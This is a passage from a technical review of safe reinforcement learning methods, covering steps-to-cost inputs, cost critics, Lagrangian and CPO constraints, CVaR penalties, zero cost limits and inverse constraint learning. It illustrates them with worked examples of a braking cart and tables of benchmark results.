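Adding steps-to-cost as an input raised return and reduced unsafe steps in all eight comparisons, but the two improvements differed greatly in size. On the Goal task, CPO's return rose by 86%, while its unsafe steps fell by 7.5%, the largest reduction in the table. Returns also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.28 for plain CPO and 2.28 with the extra input.

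The cost limit in these experiments was 10 per episode. If the episodes had Safety Gym's usual length of 1,000 steps, the limit was 1 unsafe step per 100, and every figure in the cost columns exceeds it. CPO averaged about 16 unsafe steps per episode over training without the model and 15 with it. These averages include early episodes, before the agent has learned to avoid hazards, so the final policy may stay within the limit even where the average exceeds it. But unsafe steps in early episodes also matter for safe exploration, and by that measure steps-to-cost leaves most of the problem unsolved.

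It had a larger effect on two other tasks. A simulated robot hand trained with CPO to turn a pen dropped it 4,797 times during training instead of 6,667, or 28% fewer times. On the driving simulator, CPO's total cost fell by 26% and its success rate rose from 9% to 47%. CRPO's success rate on the same simulator also more than doubled, but its cost fell by less than 3%.

Mani and colleagues also varied the robot's sensors on the Goal task. They report that steps-to-cost reduced CPO's cost rate by 20% to 30%, but these percentages need correcting, because the averages printed beside them give reductions about half as large or smaller.

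| Sensor | Return | Unsafe steps per 100 | Printed reduction | Reduction calculated from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 6.45 → 11.63 | 1.61 → 1.49 | 19.67% | 7.5% |
| Depth camera | 3.78 → 9.44 | 1.91 → 1.66 | 27.47% | 13.1% |
| Colour camera | 2.54 → 8.13 | 2.0 → 1.7 | 30.01% | 15.0% |

The printed figures match the reduction in the excess over 1 unsafe step per 100. For the lidar, the excess falls from 0.61 to 0.49, a 19.67% reduction. The figures therefore probably measure progress towards the cost limit, although their column heading describes them as the change in cost rate. (The lidar return for plain CPO also differs between the two tables, at 6.25 and 6.45.) After the correction, the trend is still that the agent gains more from a ready-made estimate of danger when a sensor's output is harder to interpret, which agrees with the result on the island.

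### Where the gain comes from

Mani and colleagues compared three versions of the extra input for CPO, which already trains a cost critic to estimate danger. A single number, the expected likelihood of entering an unsafe state under the current policy, brought no improvement, and they suggest that the cost critic already captures the same information. The distribution over steps did help, even when learned only from the current policy's episodes. The full method, which adds data from earlier policies, helped most. Knowing when a failure is likely to come therefore seems more useful than knowing how likely it is.

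Mani and colleagues also tested whether the estimate carries over to a new task. They trained the steps-to-cost model on the Button task, froze it, and gave it to a CPO agent that was learning the Goal task from scratch. This agent learned faster than plain CPO and met the cost limit sooner, though a model trained on the Goal task itself gave better results in the end. When the transferred model could keep learning, it caught up with the one trained from scratch. To make the transfer possible, they had merged the robot's lidars into one that reports the nearest object in each direction and its type. The two tasks also share the same hazard circles, so the test shows that an agent can reuse what it has learned about a familiar kind of hazard, but not that it can recognise danger in general.

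A separate team, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), has since tried the method on recorded traffic. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, they replayed scenes from two driving datasets, Waymo and NuPlan, in a simulator. They trained each agent on 5,000 scenes and tested it on 1,000 others. Colliding or leaving the road adds 2 to the cost. The table shows the average cost per scene, again without and with steps-to-cost.

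| Algorithm | Waymo | NuPlan |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 1.57 → 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 2.49 → 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 3.24 → 2.75 |

Cost fell for four of the five algorithms on Waymo and three on NuPlan, but where it rose on NuPlan, it at least doubled. The recorded expert driving had a cost of 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on NuPlan. Keswani and Bhattacharyya conclude that the benefit depends on the algorithm and the data. On NuPlan, TRPO-PID's success rate rose from 52% to 71% while its cost doubled. An agent that can tell how close it is to a collision may use that information to keep a wider safety margin or to get by with a narrower one, and if a method only adds this input, the rest of the training determines which the agent does.

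### Distance to remembered danger

Another way to measure distance from danger is to ask how closely the present situation resembles past trouble. Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, did this on three small grid maps with lava. An encoder, which is a neural network that compresses its input, turns each picture of the grid into a list of 50 numbers, or in other words a point in a 50-dimensional space. The training data label each state as safe or unsafe, where unsafe means that the agent is in lava or could enter it with its next action. If z₁ and z₂ are the points for two states, the contrastive part of the loss is

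‖z₁ − z₂‖² if the labels match, and max(0, 10 − ‖z₁ − z₂‖²) if they differ.

One part of the loss pulls states with the same label together and pushes states with different labels at least √10 (about 3.16) apart. A second part keeps enough detail in the 50 numbers to reconstruct the picture.

While exploring, the agent stores the points of up to 100 states in which its next move went wrong. At every step it compares its current point with ten of the stored ones, and if the average distance is below 2.5, it treats the state as unsafe. In those states, a second check usually replaces an action that looks dangerous. Doan and colleagues took this second check from earlier work, which applied it in every state. The check marks any action with a below-average value as unsafe. Almost every state has such an action, so an agent that used the check everywhere stayed near its starting point and never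 reached the goal. Limiting the check to states that resemble the stored ones let the agent finish the maps. This agent entered lava more often than the one that stayed near its starting point, but much less often than a plain DQN. Each method was run only three times, so the evidence is weak.

The method is better understood as a classifier with a horizon of one step, because distance in this learned space does not count steps. If training succeeded perfectly, every unsafe state would share one point and every safe state another, so a state two actions from the lava would be as far from the unsafe point as a state twenty actions away. An intermediate distance would reflect uncertainty about which group a state belongs to. The agent in these maps can turn left, turn right or move forward, so an agent that stands beside lava but faces along it needs two actions to fall in. Its state therefore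 counts as safe, and the loss pulls it towards the states at the far end of the map.

*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) also relies on resemblance, but its agent doesn't have to fail first. The agent is given a few short sequences of images that lead up to a dangerous event. A network compares its last three observations with these examples, and the closer the match, the larger the penalty. Three observations can also show which way something is moving, which a single lidar reading could not. The agent learned to avoid danger in a simulated 3D world where death ends the episode but the environment gives no negative reward for it. Changing the threshold for the fear response produced a range of behaviours that the researchers liken to anxiety disorders.

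### Ten steps from the barrier

A step count with a limited horizon can miss a crash that is already unavoidable. When the cart from the first section is at d = 55, v = 11, its stopping distance is 11 × 10/2 = 55, so it cannot stop in time. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it covers 10 cells, then 9, then 8, and reaches the barrier on the tenth step. A steps-to-cost model with a horizon of eight would label this state 8, the same label it gives a cart that never crashes. The next two states also get the label 8, and the first lower label comes three steps after the start, at d = 28, v = 8.

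The label also depends on how the agent drives. A cart that coasts from the same doomed state hits the barrier in five steps, so the state gets the label 5. A better driver takes longer to hit the barrier, so its data make the state look safer. The state d = 1, v = 1 is recoverable, but an agent that coasts from it produces the label 1, so a model trained on that agent's experience would rate it as more urgent than the doomed state.

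Intrinsic fear has a related difficulty when the fear radius is too short. If a cart brakes fully but one cell too late, it can't avoid the crash from any state in the last eight steps. A fear radius of eight would then mark only those states as dangerous, when fear can no longer help. The unsuccessful Cart-Pole agents had this problem.

Mani and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem on a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. An agent at the start of the track is already in great danger, but the model rates it as low-risk because the end is so many steps away. They add that such cases are not typical of robots and other high-risk agents. The cases seem more common than that, since any heavy vehicle at speed is, like the cart, on a short one-way track. The cart's track lasts at most v − 1 steps, so a horizon of 11 is enough at a speed of 11, and the 80 steps that Mani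 and colleagues used in Safety Gym would cover far higher speeds. On their track, as in LaValle's cave, the horizon would have to be as long as the whole route. Fixed horizons are still in use. For example, the safety critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) predicts whether the system will stay safe over the next H steps.

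A longer horizon would still not tell the agent whether it can avoid the failure. At v = 11, the cart can barely stop in time from d = 56 and cannot stop in time from d = 55. If it coasts, it crashes after six steps from d = 56 and five from d = 55, and those two labels don't show that only the first crash was avoidable. The labels would separate the two states if the agent always braked as hard as it could, but an agent that is still learning to drive does not.

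## Does a limit on expected cost keep an agent out of hazards?

A steps-to-cost model predicts when an agent will fail if it keeps behaving as it has. Algorithms that enforce a cost limit usually rely instead on a cost critic, which combines the chance of a failure and its timing in a single number. The critic estimates the expected discounted sum of costs and the limit caps that same quantity, so an algorithm can compare them directly. But the critic's estimate can be a poor indicator of which states are dangerous.

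### What a cost critic measures

The critic learns by repeating the update

Q_C(s, a) ← c + γ E[Q_C(s′, a′)],

where c is the cost in state s, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the current policy takes there. This is the Bellman equation with cost in place of reward and the policy's own next action in place of the best one.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the cart's policy brakes at any speed above 1 and otherwise coasts. A crash costs 1 and ends the run. This policy slows the cart but never stops it, so a moving cart always hits the barrier. The crashed state has a value of 1. The update multiplies the value by γ for each step back from the crash, so the state (d, v) = (1, 1) gets 0.9, (2, 1) gets 0.81, and (5, 1) gets 0.9^5, or about 0.59.

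The cart at (55, 11) brakes at every step and hits the barrier on the tenth, so its value is 0.9^10, or 0.35. The critic therefore rates a cart that cannot avoid the barrier as less dangerous than one that would be permanently safe after braking once. Both values are correct because each depends on the policy and the discount factor as well as the state. If the policy braked at every speed, (5, 1) would score 0 and (55, 11) would still score 0.35. With the original policy and γ = 0.99, the scores would be 0.95 and 0.90.

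Comparing actions helps a little. At (5, 1), braking scores 0, coasting 0.59 and accelerating 0.66, and the zero shows that the cart can still avoid the hazard. But the cart may be able to avoid it even when no action scores 0. At (56, 11), it can just stop in time, yet even braking scores 0.31 because this policy would coast over the last cell. Distinguishing (56, 11) from (55, 11), where the cart can't stop in time, requires a safety value, which assumes the safest possible driving from then on.

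A score of 0.35 is also ambiguous about timing. It could mean a certain crash in ten steps or a 39% chance of a crash on the next step. A steps-to-cost model distinguishes these cases.

### From a fixed penalty to a moving one

The simplest way to use the cost is to subtract it from the reward at a fixed rate λ, so that the agent maximises J_R − λJ_C. Suppose a robot can choose between two policies, with no discounting. The fast policy earns a reward of 10 and spends 40 steps per episode in hazards, while the careful one earns 6.2 and spends 20. The cost limit is 25 such steps. The careful policy scores higher only if λ is above 3.8/20, or 0.19. If λ is smaller, the robot chooses the fast policy and breaks the limit.

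A designer who knows the limit but not the policies cannot work out the 0.19. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, state the general condition that the penalty rate on cost above the limit must be at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier of the best solution. This multiplier measures how much extra reward the agent could earn per unit increase in the limit, and it is known only once someone has solved the problem.

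A very large penalty can also make an agent too cautious. Hazra and colleagues describe a robot that has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond. If it gains too much by staying away from the water, it takes a long way round and never arrives. Their method gives the agent a bonus for staying under the limit, but the bonus levels off. If x is the estimated excess over the limit, the penalty is x when x is positive and α(e^(x/α) − 1) when x is negative. With α = 1, an agent that is one unit under the limit gets a bonus of 0.63, and one that is ten units under gets almost exactly 1, so the agent gains little from extreme caution.

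Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − β)),

where β is the cost limit and η is a step size. Suppose the robot with two policies starts with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.005. It prefers the fast policy, which costs 40, so λ rises by 0.005 × 15 to 0.175. That is still below 0.19, so the robot drives fast again and λ rises to 0.25. Now the careful policy wins. Its cost of 20 is under the limit, so λ falls to 0.225, then 0.2, then 0.175, at which point the robot goes back to driving fast.

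From then on the cycle repeats, with one fast batch for every three careful ones. The average cost is exactly 25, although neither policy has that cost, and if training ends at λ = 0.175, the designer gets the policy that breaks the limit. Real agents change their behaviour more gradually, which makes the swings smaller, and the PID variants mentioned earlier reduce them further. But the penalty still reacts to violations after they have happened. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, point out that two well-known methods of this family offer a guarantee only for the final policy, not for the policies used during training.

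### Building the limit into each update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy along the way to respect the limit. Their algorithm, CPO, replaces the penalty with a constraint on each update:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes. From these it estimates the reward, the cost and how a small change in the policy would affect each.
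2. The algorithm considers only policies close to the current one. This trust region contains the policies whose action probabilities differ from the current ones by at most δ on average, measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
3. Among the policies in the region that it predicts will meet the cost limit, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward.
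4. If the region contains no such policy, it takes a recovery step, which lowers the predicted cost as far as possible and ignores reward.

If the robot's policy has an expected cost of 40, the limit is 25, and the trust region allows a reduction of 5 per update, CPO makes three updates that aim only to reduce cost before the policy reaches the limit.

CPO needs the trust region because it has no data from policies it hasn't run. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) explains that finding exactly which policies meet the limit would require precise evaluation of policies other than the one that produced the data. CPO instead uses linear approximations of reward and cost, which are accurate only for policies close to the current one.

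Achiam and colleagues prove that the ideal form of their update improves reward and satisfies the constraint, but the practical algorithm satisfies it only approximately. The possible error is large. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, derive a worst-case bound for updates of this kind. Without a term specific to their own method, it reads

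J_C(new policy) ≤ β + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average change in expected cost, in any state, from switching to the new policy's actions for one step. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 140. A robot that incurs a cost of 1 at every step for ever has a discounted cost of only 100, so in this case the bound rules nothing out. In practice CPO does better than the worst case, though its final policies in the Safety Gym experiments still went well over the limit.

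Satija and colleagues tried to tighten the guarantee by turning the limit on a whole episode into a limit for each state. A second critic, working backwards in time, estimates the cost the agent has typically incurred by the time it reaches a state. The policy may then choose only actions that keep past cost plus expected future cost within the limit. If the robot usually reaches a state after 20 unsafe steps, a limit of 25 allows an expected 5 more from there.

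They prove that if one policy satisfies the limit, so does the next, as long as the policy changes slowly enough. For episodes of T steps with a cost of at most 1 each, the probabilities of actions in any state may shift by no more than

(β − J_C)/(2T²)

in total. With a limit of 25, a current cost of 15 and episodes of 1,000 steps, that is five millionths per update. At that rate, moving 10% of the probability from one action to another would take 20,000 updates. The proof also assumes that under any policy the agent can eventually get from every state to every other, the same assumption that Moldovan and Abbeel blamed for unsafe exploration.

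### Why critics tend to underestimate cost

All these calculations assume that the cost estimate is right on average. Gao and colleagues argue that it is usually too low, and that this explains many of the violations during training.

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions, each with a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The agent picks the action with the lower estimate. That estimate is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the fourth, so it averages 9, although the true cost is always 10. With three actions, the average drops to 8.5. On average, the agent therefore underestimates the cost of the action it picks, even though the errors across all estimates average to zero.

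When cost is over the limit, CPO and similar methods shift the policy towards actions with low estimated costs, although they don't explicitly pick the minimum. Some of those estimates are low by mistake, and the critic's update then carries the error back to earlier states. Gao and colleagues tested CPO and a PID Lagrangian method for underestimation by comparing the critic's estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes of the same policy. In the environments they plotted, the estimates were consistently too low.

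Their remedy, MICE, adds an extra cost near places where the agent has recently been in trouble. It stores unsafe states in a memory, compares the current state with its ten nearest neighbours there, and computes

c_I = √(Σ ξ/(ℓ² + ξ)),

where ℓ is the distance to a neighbour and ξ is 0.001. A neighbour at distance 0 contributes 1 to the sum, while one at distance 0.1 contributes only 0.09, so the extra cost is confined to close matches. The critic learns from the sum of the real cost and a multiple of this one. The multiple shrinks as training goes on, and shrinks faster when the critic's estimates exceed the costs the agent actually incurs.

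Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four tasks with a speed limit, with six runs each. Their learning curves show fewer violations than the baselines and similar or better returns. In one comparison they replaced the extra cost with a constant, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so adding the same amount to every estimate cannot replace raising only the estimates that need it. They set the cost limit to zero on the first constrained level of the Goal task, and report that the Point robot's policy stayed within it.

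The memory keeps only unsafe states from the previous policy, which looks risky because it will hold fewer of them as the agent becomes safer. Lipton and colleagues built their danger buffer to prevent the kind of forgetting this could cause.

### Checking each action before the agent takes it

An algorithm can also use the critic as a filter that blocks any action whose estimated danger is above a threshold. Three papers from 2020 established this approach. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) trained a safety critic to estimate the probability that an action would eventually lead to failure. They then used the critic to restrict an agent's actions while the agent learned new tasks, and it failed substantially less often during learning than agents trained with earlier methods. They left open how the critic should handle situations unlike its training data.

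In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) deliberately biased the estimate toward pessimism, the opposite of the bias that Gao and colleagues later measured. Their main result is a proven upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure at every iteration of training. *Recovery RL* (2020) gave the agent two policies, one that pursues the task and one that takes over when a violation is likely and steers back to safety. The agent learned where the dangerous zones were by using previously collected data. It traded off violations against completed tasks 2 to 20 times more efficiently than earlier methods in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot.

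A filter can't account for anything the critic's score leaves out. Suppose the cart's critic uses γ = 0.9 and the filter blocks every action that scores above 0.3. At (5, 1), the filter blocks coasting, which scores 0.59, although the cart could still brake on the next step. At (231, 20), where the cart can still stop, the filter allows it to accelerate to (210, 21), where it no longer can. The filter allows this because the crash is 21 steps away, so the score is only 0.9^21, or 0.11. With this discount and threshold, the filter allows any action that leads to a crash 12 or more steps away.

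*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, by Ju, Peters and Arenz, replaces the discount with a fixed window. Its critic estimates the probability that a simulated four-legged robot will stay on its feet for the next H steps. Five networks each make this estimate, and the method gives most weight to the pessimistic ones. When an action would reduce the predicted safety too much, a filter changes it by about the smallest amount needed to fix this. A window of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and tended to be overcautious.

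To adjust an action, the filter has to predict its effect. One version predicts the next state with a model of the robot's dynamics, which uses the simulator's standard settings, and then applies the critic to that state. To test what happens when the model is wrong, Ju and colleagues moved a robot trained on flat ground to uneven terrain and pushed it harder. Over about 15 steps, the critic's value for the predicted states dropped to about 0.5, while its value for the states the robot actually reached stayed close to 1, so the filter corrected actions that needed no correction. The researchers warn that the opposite error could hide an approaching fall, though the run they show contains only the false alarm.

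A second version of the critic takes the action as an input and learns its effect from experience, so it doesn't need the model. This version coped better with pushes and unfamiliar terrain, but the version with the model did better when there were frequent random errors in the robot's actions. Neither version has been run on a real robot. The method's treatment of uncertainty is also questionable, because the filter makes smaller corrections when the five networks disagree. The reduction should usually be slight with the published settings, but disagreement is a sign of an unfamiliar situation, where weaker corrections are undesirable.

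### Looking at the worst episodes

An average also does not show how cost is spread over episodes. The two robots in the earlier example both average 25 unsafe steps, but conditional value at risk (CVaR) distinguishes them. At the 90% level, CVaR is the average cost over the worst tenth of episodes. This is 25 for the robot that is equally unsafe in every episode and 250 for the robot whose violations all fall in one episode out of ten.

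To control the tail of a distribution, an agent needs to estimate more than its mean. Quantile regression trains a network to estimate several points of the distribution, such as the values that the result will stay below in 10%, 20% and 90% of cases. In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate 32 quantiles of a cost that measures progress towards the goal. They added a penalty to the training loss when the CVaR of a separate cost, for collisions and restricted areas, exceeded a threshold.

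They tested three versions of the algorithm on a wheeled robot in Safety-Gymnasium, with 100 test episodes each.

| Version | Goals reached | Average violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| No safety penalty | 239 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |
| Penalty on the average cost | 329 | 0.06 ± 0.01 |
| Penalty on the CVaR | 448 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |

The version with the CVaR penalty reached far more goals, but its violation cost was the same as with no penalty at all. The results therefore don't support the abstract's claim of fewer collisions. They also don't show that the penalty shrank the tail of the cost distribution, since the cost column contains only averages.

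The loss function may explain this. In Enwerem and colleagues' formula, the penalty depends on costs already stored in the replay buffer, not on the network's weights. Gradient training on that term would leave the network unchanged, unless the code connects the two in a way the formula doesn't show. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about CVaR, which is still a sensible quantity to limit when rare, severe episodes matter most.

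### Setting the limit to zero

If any violation is unacceptable, the obvious limit is zero. Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of zero means the probability of a violation is zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, explain why existing methods handle this case badly. In a Lagrangian method, the expected cost minus the limit, J_C − 0, is never negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. If it starts too low, the agent stays unsafe for a long time, and if it gets too high, the agent stays overcautious.

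CPO has a different problem, which is that a single update can rarely reach a policy with zero cost. The algorithm therefore keeps taking recovery steps that ignore reward. Wagner and colleagues use a two-state example to show that this can leave the agent stuck with a bad policy. The agent can enter a second state where one action is unsafe and the other earns a reward. The best policy is to enter and take the rewarding action. But CPO never increases the probability of entering, because that would raise the cost as long as the agent sometimes takes the unsafe action there.

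Wagner and colleagues' algorithm, SB-TRPO, calculates how far cost could fall within the trust region and requires each update to achieve at least a fixed share of that reduction, 75% in the main experiments. The update can use the remaining freedom to raise reward. The researchers prove that in a finite problem, an idealised version converges to the lowest achievable cost and to the highest reward available at that cost.

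SB-TRPO was compared with ten other algorithms on level-2 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with every cost limit set to zero. Each cell in the table gives the share of episodes without a violation, followed by the average reward in brackets. In the Circle task, the robot must drive around a circle without crossing boundaries. C-TRPO is a variant of CPO that reshapes the trust region to contain only safe policies. CUP corrects each update by projecting it back towards the cost limit.

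| Algorithm | Car Circle | Point Push | Car Push | Point Goal | Car Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% (7.5) | 79% (0.43) | 71% (0.53) | 68% (2.4) | 66% (2.1) |
| CPO | 99% (0.96) | 77% (−1.6) | 93% (−1.4) | 86% (−1.5) | 82% (−0.89) |
| C-TRPO | 97% (0.56) | 83% (−1.7) | 88% (−1.3) | 88% (−2.5) | 89% (−2.1) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% (13) | 78% (−0.65) | 89% (−0.21) | 79% (0.11) | 75% (0.29) |
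| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% (8.7) | 59% (−0.47) | 65% (−0.20) | 47% (2.8) | 45% (2.6) |
| CUP | 75% (9.6) | 67% (0.18) | 47% (−0.03) | 15% (7.2) | 15% (6.1) |

On the Goal tasks, SB-TRPO is the only one of these six that both avoids violations in more than half of its episodes and earns a substantial reward. CPO and C-TRPO are safer, but their rewards are negative, which suggests that their robots mostly keep away from both hazards and goals. On two other tasks, which impose a speed limit, SB-TRPO avoids violations in 98% and 100% of its episodes, about the same as CPO.

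Even with a cost limit of zero, SB-TRPO's robots broke the rule in about one in three Goal episodes. The average cost across all Goal episodes was 18 unsafe steps, which would pass the usual benchmark limit of 25. About two thirds of the episodes had no unsafe steps, so the rest must have averaged more than 50 each.

Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and noisy gradient estimates limit all the methods, and they recommend additional safeguards when deploying such a policy. They do not address safety during training, which they assume takes place in a simulator.

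### When an expected-cost limit makes sense

Wagner and colleagues accept positive limits on costs such as wear or battery use, where some is tolerable. They object to such limits when each unit of cost is a catastrophe, because the agent will tend to incur as much cost as the limit allows. When they raised the limit from 0 to 15 for the baseline algorithms, violations on the easier tasks rose to match, with little gain in reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly, but safety clearly worsened.

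Discounting strengthens their objection. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that is certain to crash at step 500 has a discounted cost of 0.99^500, or about 0.007, which satisfies a limit of 0.01. An agent can therefore meet the limit by delaying a crash instead of avoiding it.

A limit of zero can make a task impossible. For the cart with slipping brakes, the only policy with zero cost is to stand still. Roads and factories can't operate without some risk either, so an engineer has to accept some probability of failure. A limit on expected cost is exactly a limit on that probability if the first failure in a run has a cost of 1, later failures have a cost of 0, and costs aren't discounted. A limit of 0.001 then allows an average of one failed run in a thousand. Safety Gym doesn't meet the second of these conditions, because the robot keeps collecting cost after its first violation.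 Its limit of 25 is therefore almost no guide to how often a robot enters a hazard.

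## What is learned when constraints are inferred from safe behaviour?

The algorithms in the previous section all start from a cost function that somebody has already written. Writing one is easy when the hazards are circles on a simulated floor, but *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that has to avoid terrain on which it would flip over. An experienced driver may recognise such terrain without being able to define it. Other constraints are partly a matter of taste, such as the requirement in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) that a self-driving car avoid uncomfortable manoeuvres.

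Inverse constraint learning tries to infer an unknown constraint from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert who obeys it. The learner usually also knows what reward the expert was trying to earn. If the expert passed up behaviour that would have earned more, the learner concludes that the constraint forbade it. For example, a driver in a hurry who goes around a wood presumably can't drive through it.

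### Ruling out cells on a grid

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this reasoning into a puzzle. They divide the space into cells, each of which is either safe or unsafe. Their program knows how the machine moves and how the task scores a path, for example by its length. For each demonstration, it samples other paths that the machine could have taken from the same start to the same goal with a better score. If the expert's path was the best one allowed, all of these must break the unknown rule. The program then looks for an assignment of cells that meets two conditions:

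- Every cell on a demonstrated path is safe.
- Every better-scoring path contains at least one unsafe cell.

A 5-by-5 grid has 2^25, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets. In one example, the expert took the shortest route that avoided a U-shaped hazard. After four demonstrations, the first condition alone left 256 possible sets, and both conditions together left 3. No further demonstration could have separated those three. Either or both of two remaining cells could have been unsafe, because no better-scoring path went through only one of them.

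Chou and colleagues prove that, more generally, demonstrations can show a state is unsafe only if it lies within one step's travel of the hazard's boundary. A path into the middle of a hazard has to cross its edge first, so the edge alone could explain why the expert avoided that path. This limit does little harm, because a robot that never crosses the edge never reaches the middle. Gaps in the inferred edge matter more. When the score is path length, for instance, the method can't prove that the cells along a long straight edge are unsafe, because no shorter path passes through just one of them.

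The expert also has to be close to optimal, or the program will treat careless detours as evidence of hazards. Chou and colleagues tested a version for human drivers in a simulator. It treats an alternative path as certainly unsafe only if the quantity the driver is trying to minimise is below 90% of its value on the driver's own path. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability that the path is unsafe falls linearly from 1 to 0, so a path at 95% counts as unsafe with probability 0.5.

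### A loop with two players

Grids become impractical when the state has many dimensions. With 200 cells per dimension, three dimensions already require 8 million cells. Qadri and colleagues instead use an algorithm published by Kim and colleagues in 2023, which represents the constraint with a neural network and learns it as a game between two players:

1. The constraint starts out forbidding nothing.
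2. The policy player trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint, using constrained training of the kind described in the previous section.
3. The constraint player trains a classifier to distinguish the states that the learned policies visit from those that the expert visits. It assigns a high cost to states that only the learned policies visit.
4. The two players repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new constraint.

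In the example of the wood, the first policy drives straight through the trees. The expert never does, so the constraint player forbids that route. The next policy tries another shortcut, and this repeats until the learned routes resemble the expert's. Demonstrations of several tasks help, because different starts and goals lead past different parts of the wood. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the same loop as a step towards learning a control barrier function, which a controller can use to keep a machine inside a safe region.

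Unlike the grid method, the loop doesn't need equations for the machine's motion, but its policies discover hazards by driving into them, which is acceptable only in a simulator. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) tries to avoid these violations by learning a model of the machine's motion from the expert's recordings. The method uses this model to generate paths near the demonstrations that would earn more reward, and treats them as examples of unsafe behaviour. The training loss also uses a standard property of constrained optimisation, that wherever reward pulls the expert towards forbidden states, the constraint must push back equally hard. In simulation, the method recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from a fixed dataset. However, the model is trained only on safe driving,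 so its predictions become less reliable as the generated paths move away from the recorded ones.

### Doomed states look forbidden

Qadri and colleagues argue that the loop recovers the unavoidable-failure set rather than the failure set, which in the example is the location of the trees.

The cart from the first section shows why. Its expert driver wants to go fast without hitting the barrier. Suppose the rule is "never let d reach 0". The driver then never enters the state d = 3, v = 3, because a cart in that state can't stop in time. A second rule, "never let d fall to v(v − 1)/2 or below", forbids the whole unavoidable-failure set. A driver who always obeys the first rule also obeys the second, since breaking the second leads to a crash. The converse holds because the unavoidable-failure set includes the failure set. The two rules therefore permit the same policies and have the same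 best policy, so an observer who sees only safe driving can't tell which rule the driver has in mind.

This shows that the two sets are indistinguishable, but not which one an algorithm will choose. Qadri and colleagues answer that question for an idealised version of the loop, in which a single round is enough. Both the expert and the first learned policy receive a bonus for varied behaviour, so each visits every state that its constraint allows. The learned policy has no constraint yet, so it goes everywhere, while the expert goes everywhere except the unavoidable-failure set. The best possible classifier gives each state the value

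ĉ(s) = log(ρ_learner(s)/ρ_expert(s)),

where ρ is the frequency of visits. A state that the learner visits twice as often as the expert gets log 2, or about 0.69. A state that the expert never visits gets an infinite value. If only infinite values count as unsafe, the inferred set is exactly the unavoidable-failure set.

The proof requires an exact solver and an expert who visits every state from which failure can be avoided. Real experts leave many safe states unvisited. If the cart's driver never went faster than 4, every state with a speed of 5 or more would look forbidden, even a thousand cells from the barrier. The classifier learns something closer to the set of states that the learner visits and the expert doesn't, which matches the unavoidable-failure set only if the demonstrations cover every other state. Combining many tasks improves the coverage. *Active Constraint Learning in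 High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method for choosing the start and goal of each new demonstration to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the constraint.

Both the failure set and the unavoidable-failure set satisfy the conditions of Chou and colleagues' grid method, so it can't distinguish them either. But the method can be restricted to listing cells that are unsafe in every possible solution. Since the true failure set is one of the solutions, this list can't include states where failure is unavoidable but hasn't happened yet, provided that the grid lines up with the hazard and the program samples the paths finely enough. However, the list usually leaves out much of the hazard.

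### An agile car and a sluggish one

Qadri and colleagues tested their claim on a simulated car whose state consists of its position and heading. The car had to drive between various starts and goals without hitting a circular obstacle of radius 1. The experts were policies trained with PPO and given the obstacle's location. For each of two versions of the car, the researchers ran five rounds of the loop with about 200 demonstrations. They also calculated the unavoidable-failure set numerically on a grid with 200 cells in each of the three dimensions, using a method described in the next section.

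The two versions differ in how strongly the driver can control the car. Both cars roll forward at a speed of 0.6 unless the driver intervenes. The agile car can change this speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at up to 1.5 radians per unit of time. The sluggish car's limits are both 0.7. A disturbance such as wind can push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis, or about 0.85 diagonally.

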